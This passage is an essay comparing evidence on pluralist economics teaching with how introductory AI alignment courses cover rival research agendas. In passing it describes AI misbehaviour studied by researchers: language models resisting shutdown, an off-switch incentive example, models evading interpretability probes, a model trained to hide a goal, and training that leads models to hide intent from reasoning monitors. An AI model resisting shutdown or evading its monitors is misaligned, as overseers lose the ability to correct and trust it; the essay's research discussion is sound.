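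Cooper and Ramey associate the two strongest areas with pluralism and the two weakest with mainstream teaching, and suggest that the weak scores may even strengthen the case for pluralism. A critic could equally see the weak scores as a drawback of pluralism, since 63 per cent of the graduates considered quantitative skills important in their later lives. Neither interpretation is well supported without a comparison group of graduates from another college. The survey also went to people who had only minored in economics and did not have to take Political Economy, so some of them may have been rating a fairly ordinary set of courses. The published version, Cooper and Ramey (2014), in *Pluralism at work*, still concludes that a pluralist approach is "highly effective" in giving students the opportunity to develop critical thinking.

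Other researchers have overstated findings like these. Cioni and Rossi write that pluralist teaching "has also been shown" to improve students' understanding of conventional economics, and cite the British group discussions. The students in those discussions said they understood more, but nobody checked whether they did. Similarly, Deane and colleagues cite Marcovitch's interviews as evidence of better learning outcomes.

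### Who takes a pluralist course, and who studies it

Research on selfishness among economics students shows how hard it is to separate the effects of a course from the kind of people who take it. In 1981 Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames found that economics students were more likely than others to free ride in an experiment, keeping their own money when the group would gain if everyone contributed. They might have learned this from studying economics, or economics might attract people who already behave that way. According to Cioni and Rossi's summary of later research, some researchers found that more selfish people choose economics, some found that the teaching changes people, and one team with a particularly wide sample found both.

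Pluralist programmes raise the same problem. Students who choose a pluralist degree in Italy may already read widely, enjoy arguing and care about politics, so they might well be more satisfied and confident than students elsewhere even if every programme taught the same thing. Northampton's students had not chosen their university for its pluralism, but those who liked the course were probably more willing to answer a survey about it.

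The teachers are not typical either. Deane, Cooper and Ramey all evaluated teaching in their own departments, and Mearman and colleagues drew partly on evaluations of modules they had taught. As a precaution, Deane did not choose the interviewees or attend the interviews, and he saw the transcripts only after his colleagues had removed anything that could identify a student. This will have encouraged students to speak freely, but he still helped to interpret what they said.

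Even a neutral evaluator would have to separate the effect of the syllabus from the enthusiasm of the lecturer who designed it. People who redesign a course usually believe in it, so they prepare more and teach with more energy, and students notice. The results could be much worse if the same syllabus became compulsory and passed to a lecturer who thought Marx was not worth teaching. A department deciding whether to require pluralist teaching needs to know what happens with its average lecturer.

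### Tested skill and later research

Sorting the results by outcome shows how heavily the evidence depends on students' opinions.

| Outcome | Study and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Mearman and colleagues, 23 British volunteers | Most preferred several perspectives, some were confused |
| Satisfaction | Deane and colleagues, 23 of 71 students | 20 wanted more alternative theory |
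| Satisfaction | Cooper and Ramey, 68 current students | 92% satisfied, compared with 81% nationally |
| Satisfaction | Ciccotosto, students at Italian universities | Higher in pluralist programmes |
| Satisfaction | Cioni and Rossi, 227 students using CORE | 64% fully satisfied |
| Satisfaction with the field as it is | Schweitzer-Krah and Engartner, students at five German universities | Shared most of the criticisms |
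| Confidence | Harvey, several sections of one American course | Higher, with some influence from the instructor |
| Confidence | Ciccotosto, students at Italian universities | Higher in pluralist programmes |
| Self-reported critical thinking | Mearman and colleagues, 23 British volunteers | Better, but credited to economics in general |
| Self-reported critical thinking | Cooper and Ramey, 238 graduates | 78% rated their preparation 4 or 5 out of 5 |
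| Critical thinking, judged from interviews | Marcovitch, Toronto undergraduates | Developed with or without rival theories |
| Tested skill | None found | |
| Later research | None found | |

None of these studies randomly assigned students to a pluralist or a standard course, had examiners mark students' reasoning without knowing which course they had taken, or assessed the research that graduates went on to do. Studies that did so may still exist. The search for this comparison consisted of four web searches for particular studies by name, with no separate searches for randomised trials, blind-marked tests, graduates' research, or work published since 2020.

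The La Trobe study of CORE comes closer to measuring skill, because it used students' later marks, but it did not test side-by-side teaching. Since 2009, Cooper and Ramey's department has given beginners part of a standard multiple-choice test, the Test of Understanding in College Economics, at the start and end of the introductory course. Cooper and Ramey had not analysed the answers when they wrote their 2011 paper. The results could show whether students learn the usual concepts while also hearing about rival theories, and so address critics' fears of lower standards. They would show much less about whether students can judge between theories.

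Economists can run experiments on teaching. In 2018 John Ifcher and Homa Zarghamee found that a single lecture on neoclassical economics shifted people's behaviour towards self-interest. A department with a compulsory one-term course on rival schools could run a longer experiment without depriving anyone of the course. It would randomly assign half the students to take the course in the autumn and the other half in the spring. In January all of them would write about a policy that neither group had studied, and economists from several schools would mark the answers without knowing who had written them. Because the groups would be random, self-selection could not explain a difference between them.

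The main obstacle is the number of students. If both of Deane's classes had taken part, each group would have had about 35 students. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment of that size could reliably detect only differences of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more. Detecting a gain as small as La Trobe's 0.26 would take about 230 students in each group. Most departments would have to combine several years of students or work with other universities.

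Finding out whether pluralist teaching produces better researchers would be harder still. The closest evidence from Hobart and William Smith is that 68 per cent of the graduates rated their preparation in research skills 4 or 5, but these ratings don't measure the quality of any research they did. Only seven of the 238 worked as economists in industry or government, and most of the others worked in finance or business. At that rate, a thousand graduates would include about thirty such economists, and not all of them would do research. Someone would then have to judge their work. Journal rankings would favour the mainstream, so the judges would have to come from several schools of thought, and they might disagree about which research was good.

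## How introductory alignment courses present competing research agendas

Few economics students become researchers, but many people take an alignment course because they hope to do research. They have dozens of agendas to choose from, and experienced researchers disagree about which are worth pursuing.

### Three agendas

Interpretability researchers want to check what happens inside a model, because one that had learned to deceive its developers might behave well in every test. Nobody can read a neural network the way a programmer reads code. The model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers. Researchers try to break these down into features that match recognisable concepts, or they train probes, simple programs that search the numbers for signs of something like lying. The most ambitious want to reverse-engineer whole networks and would consider that work successful if they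 could rule out a hidden goal by inspecting the network.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes other researchers who have given up on understanding most of the network and would settle for lightweight tools that catch particular problems. These tools have limits too. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a July meeting of nearly 200 people, mentions probes that a model learns to evade.

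Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, which works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Scalable oversight researchers worry that as models take on harder work, raters may start to reward convincing mistakes. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers. Its supporters hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, so that a judge who could not solve the problem alone can still pick the right side.

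Another approach is weak-to-strong generalisation. Researchers let a weak model stand in for the human supervisor and train a stronger model on its imperfect answers. If W is the weak model's score, S is what the strong model scores after training on correct answers, and T is what it scores after training on the weak model's answers, then the strong model has recovered this share of the gap:

(T − W) / (S − W)

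If the scores were 60 for W, 90 for S and 80 for T, the share would be two thirds. A high share would suggest that people could supervise models more capable than themselves, though people may make different kinds of mistakes from a weak model.

Agent foundations researchers work on definitions and proofs because they think the main obstacle is that nobody can yet say precisely what it means for a very capable system to have a goal or to accept correction. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and none if someone switches it off. It has a reason to disable the off switch. If its designers offer 12 points for being switched off, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If they offer exactly 10, both outcomes score the same, so it has no reason to keep the switch working. The researchers would succeed if they defined an agent that accepts correction and proved that it would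 still do so after rewriting itself. Someone would still have to show that the proof applies to trained neural networks.

These agendas are partly complementary. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) combines safer training with monitoring and access controls that limit the damage if a model is misaligned anyway, and uses interpretability to improve both. AI control, a fourth agenda, focuses on getting useful work from models that may be misaligned.

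But researchers who choose different agendas often disagree about how hard alignment is. The most common approach is to keep correcting a model's outputs until it behaves well. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists the assumptions behind this approach, including that AI develops smoothly, that alignment is easier than building the relevant capabilities, and that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice. Agent foundations is probably unnecessary if all of this is true. But if it is false, a well-behaved model could give its developers false confidence, and further correction would not reveal the problem.

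### Does alignment have a paradigm?

Alignment researchers often call their field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that, like the young sciences Kuhn described, it has several schools and no solved problem that everyone accepts as a model for further work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites a series of essays by Nora Ammann, who asks what counts as evidence in alignment and how to measure progress, questions that researchers in a settled field would rarely need to ask.

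*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason the field may not settle soon. Scientists usually correct their mistakes over time, but an alignment researcher who wrongly declares a system safe may discover the mistake only after a company has released the system. The paper argues that at any given moment, most alignment research could be correct or most could be wrong, and "we may be unable to distinguish between the two".

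Other researchers describe a more settled field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) set out five problems, including scalable oversight and reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats this as the founding agenda of an AI safety paradigm, with alignment, control and interpretability growing out of it. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) counted papers on Google Scholar and found that training on human preferences dominates the literature on aligning language models. That paper argues for an alternative, edge alignment, so its account of what dominates deserves some caution, but few people in the field would dispute the basic finding.

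A different objection is that safety researchers should not be waiting for a new paradigm. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed work, argues that they have neglected decades of engineering research on making systems reliable.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "paradigm". Training on human preferences is a paradigm in Kuhn's narrow sense, because many researchers copy it and try to improve it. But they have not agreed on what would show that it still works on a system whose answers people cannot check. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a shared list of priorities, but such a list would not settle that question, because people can agree that a problem is urgent while disagreeing about what would solve it.

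### Where the papers and people are

Arb Research's review, the third in an annual series, has about 800 links, up from about 300 the year before. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website lists the number of papers and posts for each agenda and, for many agendas, a rough estimate of full-time staff. The totals below are sums of its entries.

| Group of agendas | Papers and posts | Estimated staff on some of the entries |
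|---|---|---|
| Training, testing and controlling models from the outside | 222 | Over 500 on repeated correction, 5–50 on AI control |
| Interpretability | 202 | 100–200 on reverse engineering, 50–100 on finding features |
| Theory | 65 | 1–10 on most entries |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 | 2–20 on weak-to-strong generalisation |

The table leaves out smaller groups, as well as evaluations, which measure what models can do and tend to do. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) lists 34 papers on testing capabilities alone. Only 10 of the 65 theory papers are on agent foundations, about a twentieth of the number on interpretability. Scalable oversight is larger than the last row shows, because the reviewers put another 12 of its papers, several about debate, in the first group.

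These numbers are only a rough guide. Some papers appear under more than one agenda. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and say they specialize in almost none of the subjects. They mostly captured work that is ready to publish, so the counts probably understate theory. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, someone whose work it covers reported that three titles in the entry on that work were invented, apparently by a language model, although the links were correct. A few wrong titles would have little effect on the counts, but they might keep a newcomer from finding the papers.

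Paper counts also reflect what researchers find publishable, not what is most likely to work. A course designer who divided the time in proportion to paper counts would give agent foundations a few minutes, while one who thought today's methods would fail on more capable systems might give it several weeks.

### What three introductions cover

*Technical AI Safety* is a free online course from BlueDot Impact, which says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. The course takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. For each of the six units, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then discuss the material for two hours in a group of about eight with an expert.

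A May 2026 outline from BlueDot Impact gives interpretability its own unit, with 2 hours 35 minutes of work before the discussion. Scalable oversight shares a session of 1 hour 25 minutes on "more safety techniques". BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* sets 25 minutes of required reading for that session. Only one of the three texts is mainly about scalable oversight, and the others are Google DeepMind's plan and a list of research directions from Anthropic. Debate and weak-to-strong generalisation appear only in the optional reading, and agent foundations has no session.

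The course assigns critical readings. In BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, participants must read "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability" along with introductions to the subject, and most of the optional texts are critical too. The session on human feedback also requires a text about the method's problems. This resembles the simplest of Mearman's designs, in which a lecturer adds objections to each topic of a standard course. Participants learn the objections to interpretability, but the outline has no session comparing it with scalable oversight on a single question, such as how to detect a model that is hiding its goals.

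The second interpretability session includes "Auditing language models for hidden objectives", in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only question the model and could not see its internal activity or training data, did not. A class could ask how much of the difference came from interpretability and how much from access to the training data, and what a debate between two models would have revealed.

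The second introduction, *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), is a textbook of more than 600 pages. It has nine chapters, including one on scalable oversight and one on interpretability, but none on agent foundations. The oversight chapter comes closest to a comparison, since it covers several ways of supervising a more capable system and then the experiments researchers use to evaluate them. Across chapters, however, the book treats the agendas as complementary. It calls interpretability "just one tool in our AI Safety toolbox" and predicts that safety will require many. It discusses the limitations of each tool, but a reader could finish the book without learning that some researchers think most of these tools will fail.

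*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, is not organised by research agenda. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, the section on risks covers malicious use, competition between developers, failures within organisations, and AI systems that escape control. These risks correspond loosely to the chapters on governance, collective action, safety engineering and single-agent safety. Interpretability is one topic in the single-agent safety chapter. Hendrycks also co-wrote the critique that BlueDot's participants have to read, so the small amount of space he gives interpretability probably reflects his judgement as well as the book's structure.

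| Introduction | Interpretability | Scalable oversight | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, 2023 | One unit | Two units | One unit |
| BlueDot Impact, 2026 | One of six units | Part of one session | No session |
| Grey and colleagues | One of nine chapters | One of nine chapters | No chapter |
| Hendrycks's textbook | Part of a chapter | No chapter | No chapter |

The first row is out of date, but it shows how quickly a syllabus can change. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* included 3 hours 15 minutes of reading on scalable oversight and 1 hour 40 minutes on agent foundations. A later version, still on BlueDot Impact's website, had one unit on scalable oversight and none on agent foundations. Nothing in those years showed that agent foundations was mistaken, but someone who took the course in 2023 would have a quite different idea of what alignment researchers do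 from someone who took it in 2026.

Students at MIT make a more direct comparison in a smaller course. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group, and in the fifth week MAIA expects participants to "compare approaches such as debate, task decomposition, and weak-to-strong generalization". All three are ways to supervise a system that can do more than its supervisor. Because they belong to the same agenda, the comparison leaves out the view that better supervision is the wrong goal.

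### The designers' reasons

BlueDot left out agent foundations for lack of room. In an October 2024 post, copied on Longterm Wiki, it explained that an eight-week course could not fit every active agenda and suggested readings on the missing ones. Limited room could reasonably justify any single omission, but it doesn't explain why BlueDot left out agent foundations rather than interpretability.

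In its later post *Course portfolio vision*, BlueDot Impact says it interviewed more than 50 experts and planned its new courses around the principle of defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection because any one of them may fail. Defence in depth is a good reason to teach several agendas, but it also encourages course designers to present them as layers rather than rivals, and to prefer methods that a company could use now. Agent foundations researchers have little to offer as a layer, since they want to understand what the other layers should achieve.

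*AI Safety Atlas*, a funding proposal on Manifund, gives different reasons. It argues that newcomers waste time piecing together scattered explanations, and that when a field is too hard to understand, people "either give up or specialize prematurely, missing important connections". The student feedback it reports supports part of this, since readers found the connections between concepts the most helpful part of the book. The proposal also says that Hendrycks's book covers evaluations, monitoring and interpretability in a single subsection, while the Atlas gives each much more space. This contrast helps make the case for funding, though the proposal describes the two books as complementary.

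Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who taught a university course on AI safety in 2025, avoided choosing between agendas by organising the course around two themes, measurement and scale. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), he observes that once AI researchers can measure an objective, they can usually improve on it. Students can learn to ask of every agenda how anyone would measure its success. This question will favour evaluations over agent foundations, where nobody yet knows what to measure, though an agent foundations researcher would say that the work is needed for that very reason.

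Some people want the omitted agendas restored. In a discussion under *How educational courses help build fields*, a commenter considered a separate course on conceptual questions, which might cover debates such as whether human feedback has made it easy to specify what we want from AI. Another suggested asking three to five experts what matters most in agent foundations and how they would present it in a curriculum. Such a course would be closer to what the economics campaigners wanted than anything in the table.

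### Reading widely or finding a mentor

The Atlas team favours learning broadly before specialising, and recommends its book as a foundation for people entering mentorship programmes. A reader of a draft chapter by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the book's main authors, added that even a shallow understanding of many approaches helps people identify the ones that don't work. But a beginner usually has to trust someone else's judgement about which ones those are.

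Programmes such as MATS and ARENA start from practice instead. The Atlas proposal describes them as focusing on mentorship, hands-on engineering and research development. Much of what a researcher knows, such as when to abandon an experiment, is hard to learn from a reading list, and a mentor can correct a mistake the same week. The risk is that a newcomer learns one agenda's standards and assumes the whole field shares them. Someone who spends a year finding features in neural networks may come to judge every proposal by whether it produces features.

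Newcomers can survey the field first and then work on a project. Participants in BlueDot Impact's course choose a focus only in the last unit, *Unit 6*, where they read "Become a person who Actually Does Things" and a guide to making a first contribution in under a week. They can then apply for BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project*, in which they work with an expert and which gives priority to people who have finished the course. The course takes thirty hours, less than a week of full-time work, so it hardly delays anyone. The course page quotes Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, calling it "one of the best low commitment ways" to learn about the subject. A 600-page textbook is a bigger commitment, and a beginner with an offer from a good mentor would probably do better to read it while working on the project.

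### What happened to the participants

The designers have published some results, mostly about satisfaction. Jones (2024), who worked on BlueDot's course, reports in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that participants generally liked the curriculum very much. The Atlas team says readers gave its newer chapters an average of 4.2 out of 5 and its older ones 3.7. These results cannot be compared with those of the earliest alignment courses, because BlueDot Impact admits in *Who we are* that at the start of 2023 it did not know whether participants were doing the reading.

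A copy of BlueDot's home page on Longterm Wiki says that 25 per cent of graduates report landing "impactful roles" within six months. The current course page says that hundreds of the 10,000 people BlueDot has trained now work on making AI go well, but 25 per cent of 10,000 would be 2,500. The two claims may use different definitions, or the 25 per cent may cover only recent graduates or those who replied to a survey. Neither claim shows how many graduates would have found such jobs without the course, and many people presumably apply because they are already looking for one.

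None of these figures measures whether participants became better at choosing a research question, but one graduate's blog post, *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, shows that the choice of material can matter. The graduate, a software engineer who had already done some reading, writes that the interpretability unit changed what he was working on. If he had taken the course in 2023, he would also have spent 1 hour 40 minutes reading about agent foundations, and might have preferred it.

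## What the economics case implies for teaching alignment agendas

Economists have argued for about fifty years over whether to teach rival schools. Designers of alignment courses could learn from that debate if the two fields are alike in the relevant ways. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how the two fields teach beginners, but researchers have compared the fields themselves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that disputes over treating human values as preferences resemble "similar debates in economics, decision theory, and philosophy". Others have likened alignment to optics before 1800 or computer science before 1970.

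Economics is a useful comparison for alignment, though much better on some points than on others. Some alignment researchers think the Apollo programme is a better comparison than any young science. Engineers agree on what they are trying to build, so they can test each part and discard whatever fails, whereas post-Keynesian and Austrian economists may not agree on what a good explanation looks like. This objection would be decisive if alignment researchers shared a goal and could test the finished product, but they agree less about the goal than the Apollo comparison implies, and they cannot yet test a system much more capable than today's.

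### A dominant practice without a standard textbook

Neoclassical economics has most of the jobs, the leading journals and the textbooks. Its nearest equivalent in alignment is repeated correction, which over 500 people work on and which, according to Arb Research, most of the industry funds. Three people work on the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of human and artificial agents.

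However, repeated correction dominates alignment less than neoclassical theory dominated the Dutch degrees, where it took up 86 per cent of theory teaching. Arb Research also estimates that more than 100 staff test models' capabilities and more than 100 attack models to find their weaknesses. At least as many work on interpretability. On these rough figures, perhaps 60 per cent of the staff in these four areas work on repeated correction, and they make up a smaller share of the whole field.

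It also shares an idea about people with neoclassical economics. Developers often show raters two answers, A and B, and ask which is better. They then fit a scoring model on the assumption that the chance of a rater choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, raters should choose A half the time, and if A scores one point more, they should choose it about 73 per cent of the time. Economists use the same formula to infer what commuters value from whether they drive or take the train. In both cases a single number represents everything a person wants from an option. But a rater may choose an answer because it flatters her or because she has missed a mistake, and the formula treats her choice as evidence of what she wants. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the dominant practice has yet to absorb criticisms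 of this kind.

Alignment has no equivalent of Mankiw's textbook, though. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and were answering critics who say their work will destroy the world. They consider Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. Yudkowsky and Soares have long doubted that repeated correction will be enough, so the best-known book comes from a camp opposed to the one with the most jobs, whereas in economics the same school has both.

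The comparison with economics holds for jobs and funding, but much less for what newcomers read. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* calls repeated correction "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious", which suggests that its practitioners seldom write down why they expect it to work. Economics campaigners have to get critics onto the reading list, whereas an alignment course can easily have plenty of objections to the dominant practice and no good defence of it, so its designer should find or commission one.

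### Rivals and parts of one problem

The economic schools compared earlier all try to explain the same rise in prices, but many alignment agendas address different questions. A postdoctoral researcher's *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* divides the field by sub-problem, such as teaching a model the right objectives or supervising work that people cannot check. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* matches agendas with the problems they would help to solve. It lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and six that address an agent's reasons to resist being shut down or modified. Agendas that address different problems are more like subfields, such as labour and health economics, than rival schools, such as those of Marx and Hayek.

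Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, see more conflict. They distinguish three things that researchers call alignment: doing tasks as developers intend, not making society worse, and not pursuing goals that would lead a system to escape human control. A recommendation system that keeps people clicking meets its developers' aim even if it makes users addicted or polarised. A model that makes fewer false statements is better for its users and spreads less misinformation, but it is also more competent, so it might be better at evading its supervisors if it had hidden goals.

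Jha and colleagues consider the objection that these aims rarely conflict in practice. They accept that some projects serve several aims at once, such as filtering harmful material out of training data or having outsiders evaluate models. But an outside evaluator still has to decide whether to test a model for demographic bias or for the ability to copy itself to other computers. They conclude that anyone who claims the aims are broadly complementary needs to argue for it, and they have not found such an argument in the published literature.

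This is reasonable, but they show only that the aims can conflict, not how often. They leave it to future experiments to measure how much reducing false statements improves the abilities a scheming model would need. The aims are also broader than research agendas. Interpretability, scalable oversight and agent foundations are all largely attempts to keep AI systems under human control, so a course designer has to look at particular pairs of agendas. The classifications below are inferences from each agenda's goals.

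| Pair | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and scalable oversight | Complementary | The judge of a debate could also use readings of the debaters' internal activity |
| Repeated correction and agent foundations | Contradictory assumptions | They disagree about whether today's methods will work on much more capable systems |
| Training models not to write down bad reasoning, and monitoring their reasoning | Contradictory in practice | The training can remove the signs that monitors look for |

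Interpretability and scalable oversight compete for staff and money, but success in one would not be evidence against the other. Repeated correction, however, is based on the belief that present methods will be enough, which contradicts the belief behind agent foundations that they will fail without new theory. A funder might still sensibly pay for both as insurance.

The last pair conflict over a single decision. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs that the model plans to cheat. They could also penalise those signs during training, so that the reasoning looks better. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and others on the danger that such training may cause a model "to hide its intent". A developer who wants monitoring to stay useful therefore has a reason not to train on the reasoning. As in the dispute over whether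 to raise interest rates, the two sides recommend opposite uses of the same tool.

The comparison with economic schools thus holds for some pairs of alignment agendas but not others. Side-by-side teaching suits pairs that contradict each other, but a teacher who presented interpretability and scalable oversight as rivals would largely be inventing the contest, which would justify the fear of a "paradigm tournament". Teachers should also explain early on that researchers use "alignment" for different goals. Otherwise the course's definition may settle part of the dispute before participants hear about it, as textbook definitions of economics can.

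### Researchers instead of citizens

Most people who study economics will use it to follow the news, vote and work in other fields, so Joan Robinson's reason for studying it, to avoid being deceived by economists, is a good one for them. Alignment courses, by contrast, largely recruit researchers, who have to produce results that other people can check. A participant who can discuss eight agendas but cannot train a small model or follow a proof is not ready to contribute to any of them.

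Thornton wanted students who take only one unit of economics to get a survey of rival schools, because they will never have another chance. That reason doesn't apply to students who go on to work in alignment, since they will have years to learn about the agendas the course left out, and this strengthens the case for teaching them tools.

But the choice of tools also favours some agendas. Arb Research classes AI control as engineering and behavioural work, while it classes some of the theory on whether AI systems will accept correction as mathematics and philosophy. Twenty hours of programming and model training would prepare participants for control but not for the theory, and they would drift towards work they already knew how to do. Neoclassical tools may steer economics students in the same way. A few hours on formal reasoning would reduce the bias. For instance, participants could take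 the agent that earns points for finishing its task or for being switched off, and try to write a scoring rule that gives it no reason to interfere with the switch.

Researchers also need some comparison of agendas because they have to choose what to work on. A researcher who picks the wrong agenda may spend three years on it, which is a greater loss than the one bad vote a voter casts after picking the wrong theory of inflation. Technical skill will help the researcher do the work well, but she can't use it to judge whether the work is worth doing.

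Some participants want to go into government instead, and economics is a much closer comparison for them. Jha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent and to appropriate technical tools for evaluating models, but its discussion of auditing does not distinguish between different meanings of alignment. An official who has to apply such a law needs to know that a test for demographic bias doesn't show whether a model can copy itself, but doesn't need to know how to train a model. Thornton's rule suits a course for such officials with almost no changes.

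### Agendas that change within a few years

Alignment agendas can change within a few years, whereas Austrian economics is about 150 years old, and Austrians will probably still be defending its theory of recessions when today's students retire. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, written in 2022, lists the Alignment Research Center as three researchers with two projects, one on getting a model to reveal what it knows and the other on testing language models for power-seeking. The testing work later became a separate organisation, METR. By 2025 Arb Research associated the centre's theorists with a different project, which uses formal explanations of a network to predict when an unfamiliar input will make it behave in an extreme way.

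The categories used to describe the field change too. In 2024 the annual shallow review divided most agendas into those that control models and those that try to understand them. A year later it divided them by whether researchers look inside the model. The reviewers also added sections on groups of interacting AI systems, on training models to have a particular character, and on the written specifications that describe how a model should behave. They keep a "Graveyard" for inactive agendas and warn that their classification is "specific to this year". Part of the change reflects their sorting preferences, since they say they now rely less on charismatic leaders and more on types of solution. But participants who memorised the 2024 headings would still have had to learn new ones in 2025.

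The underlying disagreements last much longer than individual agendas. Jha and colleagues trace the worry that machines might take control back to Alan Turing in 1951. Researchers disagreed in 2022, as they do now, about whether they can learn much about far more capable systems from evidence on present ones. Economic schools resemble these disagreements more than they resemble individual agendas.

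A course designer should therefore give more time to the disagreements and treat the agendas as current examples. The economics campaigners had reason to want permanent posts for heterodox lecturers, whose subject would still exist in thirty years. An alignment course needs regular revision more than a permanent place for any one agenda. Whoever revises it should distinguish abandoned agendas that failed from those that merely lost their funding or their leader.

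### Who can speak for a rival agenda

John Stuart Mill thought people should hear an argument from someone who believes it. An economics department may have no vacancy for a post-Keynesian, but there are post-Keynesians it could hire. Some alignment agendas have almost nobody working on them. The learning-theoretic agenda has three people, far too few to visit every discussion group on a large course. The 10,000 people BlueDot Impact has trained would make about 1,250 groups of eight.

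This shortage is unlikely to end soon. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimates that the field grows by around 20 per cent a year. At that rate it will double in just under four years, so even if nobody leaves, about half of the people who will be doing alignment research in 2030 have not started yet.

Outsiders therefore have to present many agendas, and an agenda's supporters may not recognise the description. The 2022 survey warns that the people it describes had not endorsed its summaries, and that the length of each summary depended on how much its writers happened to know. Many people who work on repeated correction would probably say that they assume much less than Arb Research's list of assumptions suggests, and that they test as they go.

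Alignment teachers also have a harder time finding criticism to assign. An economics lecturer can choose from a century of exchanges between schools, but the shallow review found technical critiques of alignment agendas "somewhat rare". Participants who read only an agenda's own papers must find its weaknesses themselves, which beginners seldom manage.

This part of the comparison holds, and the problem is worse for small agendas than in economics. A course designer can borrow a precaution from the shallow review, whose team asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts closest to their expertise. Before releasing a session on agent foundations, the designer could ask a researcher who works on that agenda whether the session is a fair account of it. The researcher could also record a short reply to the most common objection, and a thousand groups could watch the recording.

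Jha and colleagues recommend a stronger separation in research, suggesting that conferences set up separate submission tracks and reviewers for different kinds of alignment. They cite Roytburg and Miller's finding that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite their own side. Tirole's objection to a separate section for French heterodox economists applies here too, because a group that reviews only its own members can approve weak work. Jha and colleagues are themselves cautious about the proposal because they do not want to make their three categories permanent. Whatever conferences decide, a course should bring the groups together, because its participants may otherwise adopt the same division.

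### Which disputes experiments can settle

Some disputes in alignment should end sooner than they do in economics, because an alignment researcher can copy a model, change one thing and run both versions a thousand times, while an economist can't rerun 2022 without the rise in interest rates.

One of Arb Research's entries for Google DeepMind gives a good example. The company's interpretability team had worked on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into recognisable features, but gave this research a lower priority after getting negative results on practical tasks. Economists, by comparison, gave up money supply targets only after seeing them tried for several years in Britain and America. Dozens of researchers elsewhere still continued to look for features despite the one team's results. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, supporters of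 pragmatic interpretability rely on feedback from proxy tasks, which are smaller tests that stand in for the real problem. They would learn quickly whether a tool passes such a test, but not whether the test is a good substitute for the problem.

Experiments can also narrow a dispute about what a result means. Arb Research lists a paper by Jeremy Schlatter and others on language models that resist being shut down, and another by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda on whether the cause is self-preservation or ambiguous instructions. Anyone with access to the models can test this by stating clearly in the instructions that shutdown takes priority over the task. If the resistance then disappears, ambiguous instructions are the better explanation. If it continues, self-preservation becomes more plausible, though the model might instead have learned to value finishing its task above everything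 else.

The largest disputes are about systems that do not exist yet, and the available data fit both sides, much as they do in economics. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules. It also reports that this improvement has not kept pace with the higher stakes, and that dishonesty and reward hacking remain unsolved. A supporter of repeated correction can read the trend as evidence that the method is working. A sceptic can answer that a model capable enough to recognise a test would also score well, however it behaved elsewhere.

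Barnett and colleagues call such arguments "unfalsifiable" in their title. The charge is partly fair, because nobody can refute a theory in time if it predicts good behaviour until the moment of disaster. But the opposite view, that training will be enough, has a similar weakness. If its supporters take any failure in a present model to show only that developers need to do more training, no such failure can refute it.

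A partial remedy is for both sides to commit themselves in advance. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers register their predictions before an experiment and make claims no stronger than their evidence. Preregistration can make a sceptic say what she expects from the next model and an optimist say what would worry him, though it cannot produce evidence about future systems. Post-Keynesians and New Keynesians could have done the same before interest rates rose, but they would have had to wait years for a single result. Participants in an alignment course could make and check their predictions within a week.

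### Three ways to spend 40 hours

The hours below are illustrative, not taken from real courses, and nobody has tested the three designs against each other. "Tools" means skills that several agendas use, such as training a small model, designing an evaluation, examining a network's internals and following a simple proof.

| Design | Hours | Main gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Eight agendas at 5 hours each | Participants know what many researchers are trying to do | They cannot use or judge any of the agendas |
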